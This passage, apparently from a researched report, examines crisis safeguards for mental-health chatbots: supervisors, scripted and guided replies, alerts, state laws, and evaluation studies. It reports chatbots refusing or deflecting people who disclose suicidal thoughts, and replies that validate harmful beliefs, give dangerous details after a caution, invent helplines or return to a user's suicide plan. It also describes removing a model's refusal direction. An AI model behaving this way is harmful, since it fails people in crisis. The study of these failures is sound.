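The second model can still be better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August version of GPT-5 Instant with the October version on deliberately difficult conversations, with other language models grading the replies:

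| Type of conversation | Acceptable replies, August | Acceptable replies, October |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Unhealthy emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |

In conversations about intent to self-harm, the share of unacceptable replies fell by almost half, from 12.6% to 6.7%. OpenAI chose test cases that its models had been getting wrong, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use. The graders that scored the replies can also be wrong.

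A model that takes over mid-conversation has a further disadvantage because it inherits replies it did not write. It treats them as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change course. Anthropic tested a similar situation by having newer Claude models continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm in which older Claude models had sometimes responded badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 only 36%. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the spread suggests that developers should test a fallback model on conversations that have already gone wrong as well as fresh ones.

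### A guided reply with a longer memory

With a guided reply, developers can verify that the crisis protocol was in the model's instructions, but not that the model followed it. The delay is small unless another model has to check the flag first. A staffed line is needed only once the reply refers the person to one.

OpenAI has extended this idea to danger that builds slowly. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT receives these notes in later conversations when they are relevant to a serious concern, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. If Dana had mentioned suicide one evening and asked for help with the message to the sister the next morning, the replying model could learn from a note why the request mattered.

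OpenAI measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in simulated high-risk cases. For suicide and self-harm, performance improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI didn't publish the starting levels, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 30% to 45% or from 60% to 90%.

The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. If the lowest possible score is 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that most notes were slightly inaccurate, or that five in six were perfect and the sixth was badly wrong. A false note would carry over into the person's later conversations, and the model would not get the warning if a note were missing. A program can enforce a note's expiry date but can't check whether the note is true.

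### An alert to a person

The alert is the only one of these mechanisms that brings in someone who might come to the door. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how an adult user can nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. The process then has four steps:

1. An automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
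2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a brief email, text message or app notification.

The notification gives the general reason for concern and a link to advice, but no details or transcript of the conversation. Developers can verify that a reviewer approves every alert before it goes out and that no alert contains a transcript, but they can't verify the reviewer's judgement, or that the contact will see the message and know what to do.

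An hour is a long time for Dana, because the whole invented conversation could be over before a reviewer opens it. A text message sent after midnight may go unread until morning. The contact may also be the wrong person, since Dana has recently separated and may have nominated the former partner a year ago and never changed the setting. Most importantly, the alert gives Dana no reply. A language model keeps replying while the reviewers work, so an alert always needs another fallback.

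Parents can receive similar alerts about a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. According to OpenAI's October 2025 description, these alerts go out after both the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, and OpenAI shares only what parents or emergency responders need. When a user threatens other people, reviewers can ban the account and may refer an imminent danger to the police. In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

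Unlike the crisis machine's Human state, none of these alerts brings a clinician into the conversation. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was exploring a network of licensed professionals people could reach through ChatGPT, and that this would take time. A service that employs its own counsellors can offer a human reply sooner, but only when one is on duty.

### Giving control back

After every takeover, someone or something has to decide when the crisis is over. In ChatGPT's 2025 router, the detector made that decision again with every message. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that routing happened "on a per-message basis" and that each switch was temporary. If that router had flagged Dana's turn 8, it could have returned control at turn 10, when Dana says the worst has passed and asks about sleep.

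The other designs let something else end the response:

- Claude's banner disappears when the person dismisses it, and a clock determines when it can return.
- Gemini's panel lasts until the end of the conversation.
- A safety summary expires after a limited time, which OpenAI set with advice from mental-health experts.

Unlike these rules, the crisis machine requires someone to judge that this particular person is safe, because it waits for a counsellor to close the case.

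When the language model takes over again, it normally receives the text of the conversation, including whatever the fallback wrote, but that text may not show that a takeover happened. If the model treats the fallback's careful replies as its own, the tendency towards consistency that Anthropic describes might keep it careful for a few turns. Developers shouldn't rely on this, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented.

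It is safer to record the takeover outside the conversation and give the model that record with every later turn. A program can guarantee that the record is always there, but whether the model acts on it again has to be tested. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit organisation that rates technology for families, found that Claude kept to its crisis response even when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject, as Dana does at turns 9 and 10.

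Rapid switching can make a machine unstable, and in a conversation the person would notice it as a change of tone. Dana might get warm replies at turns 5 and 7 and formal ones at turns 6 and 8, with no explanation. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users when the router switched models, although Turley said it would name the active model if asked. Someone who doesn't know about the router may conclude that they said something wrong, and share less the next time.

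The engineers' remedy is to set a stricter condition for handing control back to the language model than for taking it away. This would spare Dana the changes of voice, but it would also keep people whom the detector flagged by mistake in crisis mode for longer.

### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws that bear on these choices. They differ in whether they ask for a protocol, a notice, a human or a measured result:

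| Law | Crisis protocol | Referral notice | Human involvement | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, all users | Yes | Yes | No | No, but a yearly count of notices from July 2027 |
| California, children, from July 2027 | Yes | Yes | A parent or a direct link to a helpline | Documented evaluations and later audits, with no minimum score |
| New York | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois | No | No | A licensed professional must provide any therapy | No |

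The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to people without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

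A banner or a script can satisfy the notice requirement. Switching to a better model can satisfy it only if the person also gets a referral, however good the model's replies are.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referral notices they issued. This number will be hard to interpret. A high count could come from a sensitive detector, from one that flags figures of speech, or from having many users. The count also leaves out any crises the detector missed. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law doesn't require them to report sensitivity or specificity.

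In September 2026, California added a stricter law for children, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that determines a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm must do at least one of two things. It can notify the parent, if the accounts are linked and this would not put the child at risk of serious harm, or it can give the child a quick way to connect directly to a crisis helpline. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but under the text they can offer the helpline connection instead. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent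 where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

This law comes closest to requiring evidence that a supervisor works. Before releasing a new chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and summarise the results of its evaluations. By 2029, outside auditors must begin describing the safeguards and the tests of whether they work, although companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The law does not set a minimum share of crises that a detector must catch.

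The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. California thus leaves the FDA to judge a chatbot's medical merits. The exception does not extend to the crisis protocol, so a companion chatbot that the FDA regulates would still need one if children used it.

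New York's AI companion law has applied since November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires an AI companion to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The protocol must refer the person to a crisis service "upon detection". Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the operator must tell people at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours, that they are not communicating with a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

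If "upon detection" is read literally, an operator whose detector misses Dana's turn 8 owes no referral at that moment, provided it made reasonable efforts to detect such messages. California's wording ties the notice to what the user expresses, whether or not a detector flags it. But it also requires a protocol that provides the notice, and courts may have to decide whether one missed message violates the law or only shows that a protocol is imperfect.

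Illinois took another route in August 2025 and restricted who may provide therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* aims to ensure that qualified, licensed or certified professionals deliver it. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois enacts act prohibiting AI therapy* (2025) explains that nobody may use AI to make therapeutic decisions, but licensed professionals may use it for administrative and supplementary support. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000, according to Southern Illinois Now.

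A better supervisor would not make an AI therapist legal in Illinois, because the law requires a professional regardless of the software's error rate. But *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (levon003, 2025) points out that the law exempts peer support and religious counselling. Someone like Dana can also bring up suicide with a chatbot that nobody offers as therapy, and the law has no crisis protocol for that conversation.

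## Whether crisis replies help or harm the person

A Simplex system is only as safe as its baseline controller. The Boeing 777's secondary controller has to keep the aircraft flying when it takes over, and a supervisor's fallback reply has to help the person who reads it. Developers can prove which words a fixed script will send, but they can't prove whether those words leave the person safer than the language model's own reply would have.

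Most of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers send a chatbot messages from simulated patients or posts by real people, and clinicians or other language models grade the replies. These grades can show that one reply meets professional standards better than another, but not what anyone did after reading it.

### What a script prevents

A clinician can read a script before anyone receives it, which rules out the mixed messages that language models sometimes write. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) used software to simulate six people in crisis, including a 13-year-old girl and an elderly widow. The software held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with companion apps and general-purpose chatbots. In one, the girl wrote that everyone would be better off without her. Grok 4.3, a general-purpose chatbot, gave her two crisis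 lines but wrote in the same reply, "You're allowed to cry and wish you could vanish." GPT-5.4, the model that graded the conversations, marked this as validating a harmful belief.

This is a single example, and a counsellor might defend the sentence as sympathy. But a clinician reviewing a script could have removed it. A count of referral notices, like the one California will require, would treat such a reply the same as any other referral.

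Other mixed messages are harder to defend, such as replies that open with a caution and then supply the dangerous information the person asked for. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) found some of these among the harmful replies when it tested five language models on 2,046 messages from public datasets. A language model sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and violent thoughts, or marked them as no crisis. Each of the five models answered every message three times, and gpt-4o-mini graded the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

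The share of replies that received a 1 varied by model. Among replies to suicidal thoughts, it was 0.35% for gpt-5-nano and 6.40% for grok-4-fast. Among replies to self-harm, it was 17.51% for grok-4-fast. That model's share across all messages was 2.79%, but about 60% of the messages showed no crisis, so the overall figure understates the danger to people in crisis. A supervisor's scripted reply is the same whichever model it overrides.

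A scripted reply also can't include a helpline that a model made up. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social-media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When they added a label stating what each post disclosed, the share of Gemma-3-27B's replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2% in one dataset. The errors included support services that were irrelevant or not credible.

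A program that sends a script always includes the crisis referral. In Liao and colleagues' simulated conversations with a person who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, general-purpose chatbots gave a referral in 82.9% of cases and companion apps in 5.4%. When the person had a plan, the figures were 96.7% and 17.9%.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, offer a way to weigh these advantages against a script's faults. They tested VERA-MH, a rubric for grading how chatbots handle suicide risk. Six clinicians applied it to 90 simulated conversations and agreed fairly well (alpha = 0.77). For each of five tasks, a chatbot can achieve best practice, fall short with low potential for harm, or fall short with high potential for harm. The clinicians did not grade a fixed script, but the definitions suggest how one would do:

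| Task in the rubric | What a script can do | Where it would probably fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Detect risk | Name the risk, if the detector has found it | It repeats the detector's mistakes |
| Confirm risk | Ask a fixed question about suicidal thoughts | It may ask again after the person has answered |
| Guide the person to human care | Give the right crisis service | It can't respond to reasons for not using the service |
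| Hold a supportive conversation | Avoid blame and harmful agreement | It sounds robotic and repetitive |
| Keep to the limits of an AI | State that it is an AI and give no harmful content | No obvious shortfall |

Under this rubric, robotic wording has low potential for harm, while omitting crisis resources when someone needs them has high potential. A careful script should therefore score better than silence or a bare refusal. It could still get the worst grade in an emergency, because failing to escalate an immediate risk also counts as high potential for harm. A program would fail in this way if Dana's danger became immediate and it kept sending the same helpline number.

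### What a formulaic reply costs

In the tests by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, gpt-4o-mini often answered a disclosure with an apology, "I can't provide the help you need" and general advice to see a professional. These replies typically received a grade of 3. The model's replies averaged 3.67 for messages about suicidal thoughts and 4.96 for messages that showed no crisis. gpt-4o-mini was also the grader and gave itself the lowest overall average of the five models, so favouritism can't explain its low grades. Its grades were within one point of a human expert's 84% of the time, while two experts were that close to each other 95% of the time.

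According to the paper, boilerplate may make people feel dismissed and less willing to seek help again. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, studied a related problem, in which a chatbot engages less as the person discloses more. They recruited 43 practising therapists and trainees to play fictional clients. Each client revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, one per message. After each reply from the language model OLMo-2-32b, the therapist marked what the reply contained.

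Across 829 replies, the model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. It named a specific service in 41% of replies, though some messages, such as a mention of a past depression diagnosis, may not have needed one. Only 14% of replies invited the client to keep talking about the problem, and these invitations became rarer later in the conversation. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 5% if the message came first and 0.8% if it came seventh.

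A person who has just confided in a chatbot might well take this as rejection. Judd and colleagues also cite clinical research which found that asking about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts, and that treatments work better when they address suicide directly than when they avoid it. Their own experiment is weaker evidence about how people feel, because it covered one model, only one therapist marked each reply, and the therapists marked what the reply contained rather than how a client would have experienced it.

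A program can make sure that a scripted reply always invites the person to keep talking, but it can't do much with the answer. If the person later explains why calling a helpline isn't an option, the program can only send another prepared text, which may have nothing to do with the explanation.

However, the evidence against formulaic replies applies to scripts only by analogy, because language models wrote all the stock phrases in these studies. No clinician had approved the wording, and some replies lacked the crisis number that a script would have contained. A well-written script might do better than gpt-4o-mini's apology.

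Whether a scripted reply helps also depends on what happens after it. In one conversation run by Liao and colleagues, a character on the companion app Character.AI discussed a simulated man's suicide plan with him until the platform's content filter interrupted at turn 18. The interruption may have been harmless in itself, but control returned to the language model at turn 19 with nothing changed, and the character went straight back to the plan. None of the 20 turns contained a crisis resource.

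### A crisis line in the middle of therapy

Crisis wording can also do harm if it comes at the wrong moment. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients recount a traumatic memory and stay with the distress to learn that they can survive it. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 250 moments from simulated sessions and used three other models to judge the replies.

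The judges flagged 274 cases in which a model brought up crisis lines or emergency services during a therapy exercise that did not call for them. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139 of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two. In 49 cases, Gemini mistook a client's memory for a current emergency. When one client recalled being held hostage, Gemini advised the client to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

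If a person were recalling a memory as part of an exercise, a supervisor with a fixed script would send a crisis message and stop the exercise whenever its detector misclassified the memory as a present danger. Developers could reduce the problem by having the program record when an exercise begins and ends. If the detector gave an uncertain result during the exercise, the program could then briefly ask how the person is coping instead of sending a crisis message.

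No human clinician graded the replies in this study, and the judges applied very different standards. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 0.52 for therapeutic appropriateness and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90. The researchers blame safety training, but they did not compare any model before and after it.

Their second test also makes that explanation less convincing. The same four models helped clients challenge unhelpful thoughts, a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy. In 29 cases, the researchers added signs of distress, such as a remark about thoughts of self-harm. Sonnet, which had almost never mentioned crisis lines in the first test, now added safety language in 31% of cases, typically by completing the exercise and then asking about the client's safety. Gemini, which had performed worst in the first test, never added safety language.

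The judges marked Sonnet down for this, which seems wrong. Someone who mentions thoughts of self-harm may be at risk even if they do so at the start of an exercise about housework. Under the rubric that Bentley and colleagues tested, a chatbot that doesn't ask about safety in that situation gets the worst grade.

### Whether a conversation has a safe state

Braking can leave a car safe for good, but no single command can do that for the 777. Its secondary controller has to keep flying, and each command has to leave the aircraft in a state where the next can still work. Similarly, a crisis fallback would have to keep answering, and each answer would have to leave Dana in a condition where the next could still help.

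Proving that a fallback works this way would also require an exact definition of failure, and researchers have not agreed on one. Judd and colleagues count it in a chatbot's favour if it invites the person to keep talking. In Liao and colleagues' test, Grok told the elderly widow that she could come back and talk to it at any hour, and the grader flagged this as displacing human contact. The two views are compatible if the best reply is to keep listening while helping the person reach someone else. But replies can do this to varying degrees, and a proof would require an exact threshold for failure.

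A script that refers Dana to a helpline also relies on events outside the conversation. Let *c* be the chance that someone who receives the number contacts the service, *a* the chance that the service then answers, and *h* the chance that the conversation with the counsellor helps. The chance that the referral works is

*c* × *a* × *h*,

which can't be higher than the smallest of the three. If half of the recipients made contact, nine in ten of them got through and the counsellor helped four in five of those, the referral would work for 36%. These numbers are invented. For Dana, who has said no to a helpline, *c* is probably close to zero unless the chatbot can find out why.

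None of the studies discussed here measured *c*. Simulated patients can't ring a helpline, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their grades do not establish whether a reply leads people to seek help. Companies are in a better position to find out. One with a panel like Gemini's could count how many people tap the button to call or text, and a helpline could ask callers what prompted them to call. Some people who tap the button may not reach a counsellor, but the count would still be better evidence of whether a referral helps than more grading.

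### Telling a model how to answer

A guided reply is meant to be less stiff than a script because the language model still writes it, following a crisis protocol. Goel and colleagues tested what the instructions for such replies need to contain. They gave models a label describing what a post disclosed, a response protocol developed with clinicians, both, or neither. The protocol covered acknowledging the disclosure, asking about immediate safety and connecting the person with support. GPT-5-nano then checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving false information.

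The label alone made models refuse or deflect less often, but it did not make their replies safer. On Reddit posts, the share of disclosures that Llama-3.1-8B refused or deflected fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while the share of its replies with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. The protocol alone reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. With both the label and the protocol, faulty replies fell in all 24, and no model had a fault in more than 6.6% of its replies to any dataset. A supervisor that only informs the language model of a crisis may therefore make replies worse, so it needs to give the model instructions for responding.

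The researchers also looked at why models refuse to engage with people who disclose suicidal thoughts. At each layer of the network, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called its activation. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm, and subtracted:

**d** = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests).

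The further an activation lay in the direction **d**, the more likely the model was to refuse when a user disclosed suicidal thoughts. So the mechanism that makes a model refuse dangerous requests also seems to make it refuse people asking for support.

To test this, they removed that direction from two models while the models were writing. If **h** is an activation and **u** is **d** scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

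**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **u**)**u**.

Removing nearly all explicit refusals without guiding the models on what to write instead made their replies worse. In a sample of Reddit posts that included every post the model had originally refused, the share of faulty replies rose from 44.7% to 71.4% for Phi-4-mini and from 48.2% to 71.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models also became less likely to mention the risk of suicide.

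These figures may somewhat overstate the protocol's advantage. The same research group developed the protocol and adapted the list of faults, so a reply that followed the protocol was likely to score well. The models also answered single posts and received no replies.

### The Sword Health study

Areias and colleagues tested guided replies in longer conversations, using the Sword Health supervisor described earlier. They created 200 simulated patients from posts about mental health and had them talk to either GPT-5-chat or Qwen3.5-27B. When the supervisor first confirmed a risk, the conversation split into two branches. The model received the supervisor's crisis protocol in one branch and continued without the supervisor in the other. Conversations in which the supervisor never confirmed a risk did not split. Because the two branches were identical up to the split, comparing them isolates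 the effect of the protocol well.

This produced 662 conversations. Five licensed psychologists marked the messages that showed a risk to the patient or to someone else, without knowing that they were comparing two systems. A conversation counted as unsafe if even one psychologist marked a message in it, and 499 did. The psychologists then rated how the chatbot had handled the risk in those conversations. Proper escalation meant a clear and proportionate response, with questions about safety, suitable crisis resources and follow-up. The table shows the estimated chance of each rating, after allowing for differences between raters:

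| Rating | Qwen3.5-27B alone | Qwen3.5-27B, guided | GPT-5-chat alone | GPT-5-chat, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 28.3% | 87.5% | 62.9% | 88.5% |
| Too little | 63.9% | 4.3% | 31.5% | 6.2% |
| Too much | 6.5% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| No meaningful response | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Without guidance, the models usually detected a risk but did too little about it, and they rarely missed one completely. The protocol largely corrected the inadequate responses. Qwen started far behind GPT-5-chat but matched it with the protocol, so guidance may be most valuable to developers who use weaker models. The gain for GPT-5-chat is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points.

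The protocol did not seem to make the chatbots colder. Rapport ratings improved somewhat for Qwen and showed no clear change for GPT-5-chat. But the psychologists agreed even less about rapport (alpha = 0.30) than about escalation, so the ratings could have missed a modest loss of warmth.

Timing was a bigger weakness. The supervisor was active in 400 of the conversations, and 264 of those were unsafe. Compared with the first psychologist to mark a risk, the supervisor first flagged it:

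| First flag | Unsafe conversations |
|---|---|
| Earlier | 5 |
| At the same turn | 146 |
| One turn later | 37 |
| Two or more turns later | 55 |
| Never | 21 |

The supervisor's sensitivity is 0.92 for conversations but 0.57 for individual turns, partly because a conversation counts as detected even if the flag comes late. If a psychologist marked Dana's remark about the dog in turn 6 and the supervisor reacted only in turn 8, Dana's conversation would be one of the 55. The model would reply to the remark about the dog and the message to the sister without any protocol.

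The quickest psychologist is a demanding standard for the supervisor, since psychologists often differ about when risk begins. The supervisor also kept the protocol in place for a while after a flag, so some messages it missed still received a guided reply.

The study provides less evidence about false takeovers. With a specificity of 0.85, the supervisor would have flagged about 20 of the 136 safe conversations. The psychologists rated the chatbot's handling of risk only in unsafe conversations, so the study doesn't show whether the protocol alarmed or annoyed the people in those 20. Sword Health, which built the supervisor, also funded the study and employs nearly all its authors.

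### Why guidance does not bound the replies

With guidance, about one response in eight still fell short of proper escalation. Better instructions might reduce that share, but they can't exclude a bad reply. The model computes the probability of each possible next token *i* from a score *z*ᵢ:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

An exponential is always greater than zero, so every token keeps some probability. The protocol changes the scores, which makes poor replies rarer but not impossible. Many chatbots discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, but this removes unlikely wording whether or not it is harmful.

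In Goel and colleagues' tests, Phi-4-mini did not always follow its instructions. For one dataset, they selected posts so that the model had originally refused or deflected about half. With the protocol in place, it still refused or deflected 18.5% of them.

Some faults can also affect several parts of the Sword Health system at once, because GPT-5-chat checked the classifier's flags in every conversation and wrote the replies in about half of them. If it misread a patient's indirect remark, it could dismiss a correct flag and then write an unsuitable reply. It also turned the original posts into backstories for the simulated patients, so those patients may have been easier for it to understand than real people.

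Areias and colleagues compared guided replies only with unguided ones. Whether a guided reply is better than a fixed script remains unknown, but their method could easily include a script. The conversation could split into three branches instead of two at the first confirmed risk, with a clinician-approved script in the third. However, the psychologists would probably recognise the script after seeing it a few times, so they would no longer be blind to the comparison.

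The script would probably get lower ratings on average, because the psychologists' instructions listed offering general crisis resources to someone who needed a direct safety recommendation as an example of doing too little. But a script's main advantage is that a clinician has already read the worst reply it can send. To choose between the branches, the researchers would therefore also need to compare the worst replies in each, and very bad replies may be too rare to appear in a few hundred conversations.

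Developers can combine scripts with guided replies. A program could add an approved crisis number below every guided reply, as the crisis machine does in its After state, and send the script instead if the model returns nothing or takes too long. The person would then always receive the number, even if the model followed the protocol badly. The rest of the reply could still contain a sentence like the one Grok wrote to the girl.

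## Mental-health chatbots tested in use

A few mental-health chatbots have left evidence from real users instead of simulated patients. Three of them differ in who writes the reply and in what can stop it from reaching the person:

| Chatbot | Who writes the replies | What controls them |
|---|---|---|
| Woebot, public version | Staff writers | Classifiers choose which text to send |
| Woebot, trial version | A language model, in parts of the conversation | Checks on the person's message and on the model's draft |
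| Ash | A language model trained for therapy | A separate classifier can add a crisis banner but does not replace the reply |
| Tessa, as designed | Specialists in eating disorders | Rules choose which text to send |
| Tessa, in May 2023 | Partly a generative model | Nothing that stopped it from giving dieting advice |

### Woebot's trial

Woebot, which launched in 2017, led people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Staff wrote every sentence of the public version. According to Woebot Health, classifiers sorted what a person typed into categories, such as a worry about money or a relationship problem, and used the category to pick a prewritten conversation. Another classifier checked for signs of danger. If it found any, Woebot asked whether the person wanted a list of crisis contacts. Nobody at the company watched for these messages in real time.

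*AI at Woebot Health* (Gallagher and Srinivasan, 2023) distinguishes between adding a language model to this design to interpret the person's message and adding one to write the reply. A mistake in interpretation sends the person the wrong prewritten text, while a mistake in writing can send a sentence that nobody has read before. The company let models write replies only in research studies overseen by an ethics board.

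One such study ran in October and November 2023. It gave 81 American adults a generative version of Woebot for two weeks and 79 others a rule-based version. As *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* explains, the generative version handled a message in these steps:

1. A classifier looked for clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a recent act of harm. If it found either, the message never reached the language model, and the app offered helplines.
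2. A second classifier checked whether the message was on topic. If not, the app steered the person back.
3. The language model drafted a reply. Its prompt told it not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions.
4. A filter from the model's supplier checked both the prompt and the draft for harmful content, including self-harm.
5. A program checked that the draft had the right format and contained no banned words.

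Only the last step is exact in the sense that a program can enforce it with certainty. The others depend on a model's judgement.

After the trial, two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 generated replies and checked it for advice, diagnosis, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. Every reply passed, but the reviewers noted four that they considered undesirable even though they broke none of the rules.

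Three of these went to one user, who had typed in Spanish and got answers in Spanish. The trial had recruited people who could read and write English. The Spanish replies may have been harmless, but if the developers had tested the danger classifier only in English, they had no evidence that their supervisor worked in Spanish.

The fourth reply went to someone who had said only that they were feeling hungover. The model explained that this often comes from drinking too much, and added "that can mean having a good time and creating memories." This is a bad message for a mental-health app to send to someone with a drinking problem. But the reply met the specification because it wasn't advice, a diagnosis, offensive or off topic. Nobody noticed this gap in the specification until a user mentioned a hangover.

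The 100% pass rate also covers only what the model wrote. It does not measure how many dangerous messages the first classifier missed, because the reviewers counted only the messages it flagged and did not report searching for others. The classifier's definition of danger was also narrow. Dana's remark in turn 6 about the neighbour keeping the dog expresses no clear intent, so it would have gone to the language model even if the classifier had worked perfectly.

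The trial also excluded the people for whom the classifier matters most: anyone who reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the previous 12 months. Even so, in two weeks the classifier flagged at least one message from 17 people in the generative group and 13 in the rule-based group, close to a fifth of all participants. Some of these were presumably false alarms, but developers who screen users to keep crises out of a chatbot should probably still expect the supervisor to flag messages often.

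The generative version did much better at one thing, summarizing users' problems. Both versions gave a summary and asked whether they had understood. Users agreed with 286 of 292 summaries from the generative version (98%) and 178 of 258 from the rule-based one (69%). Vague summaries are easy to agree with. In the researchers' example, a user writes that the day was stressful and that they are depressed, the app repeats this back, and the user answers "pretty much". The rule-based version could be just as vague, though, and users still said it was wrong nearly a third of the time.

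Being understood more often did not make people noticeably happier with the app. Satisfaction was 23.5 in the generative group and 24.0 in the other group, and both rated their bond with Woebot at 3.9. The trial was too small to detect modest differences. Woebot Health funded it and employed its authors.

Neither group had any serious adverse events. Both versions included the danger classifier, so comparing them can't show whether it contributed to this result. The researchers suggest a follow-up study that removes the safeguards one at a time to see what each contributes, but an ethics board seems unlikely to approve removing the danger classifier.

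The results appeared in May 2025. The company retired its app about five weeks later, on 30 June, as it had announced in April (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). The generative version had never been on general release. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation, a problem that predated the generative work (Aguilar, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). The FDA had also not told developers how to test and validate products based on language models. Nine people stayed on to build something new that would not need the FDA's approval.

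So the most tightly supervised of these systems never reached the public, and its two weeks of data are all there is.

### How Ash divides the work

Ash, made by Slingshot AI, gives its language model much more responsibility. Slingshot trained the model on therapy records with identifying details removed and then on experts' annotations. The model writes every reply, including those to people in crisis, and determines when to give a crisis number. Slingshot regards the model as the main safeguard.

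The two-step classifier described earlier works alongside it and checks only what the person types. When it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and enters a "risk mitigation mode", in which the system monitors the model's replies more closely. The mode ends after at most five turns or when the session ends, and nobody has to judge first whether the person is safer.

As with Claude's banner, this is not a takeover, because the model keeps writing throughout.

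### The audit of 20,000 conversations

*Beyond Simulations* reports an audit of real conversations with Ash, a kind of study that is still rare in this field. The researchers looked for people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm and received no crisis resources from either the classifier's banner or the model. Reading every conversation was impractical, so they used a language model as a judge to choose which ones clinicians should read.

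The researchers first drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. They ran the judge four times on each conversation because its verdict could change from one run to the next. From the conversations the judge flagged, they set aside those that Ash's classifier had also flagged, since those users had already seen the banner. Two psychologists read the rest and decided whether each conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm and, if so, whether the model had given crisis resources by itself. A third psychologist settled disagreements.

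| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| No suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 231 | 33 |
| Confirmed, so missed by the classifier | 45 | 35 |
| Of these, model gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 |
| No crisis resources at all | 3 | 0 |

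The two columns differ mainly because of the higher threshold in December. In September, 318 of the 576 flagged conversations had a flag from only one or two of the four runs. With the December threshold, the September figure would have been 258, close to December's 224. None of the three complete failures was among those 318, so the higher threshold would still have caught them.

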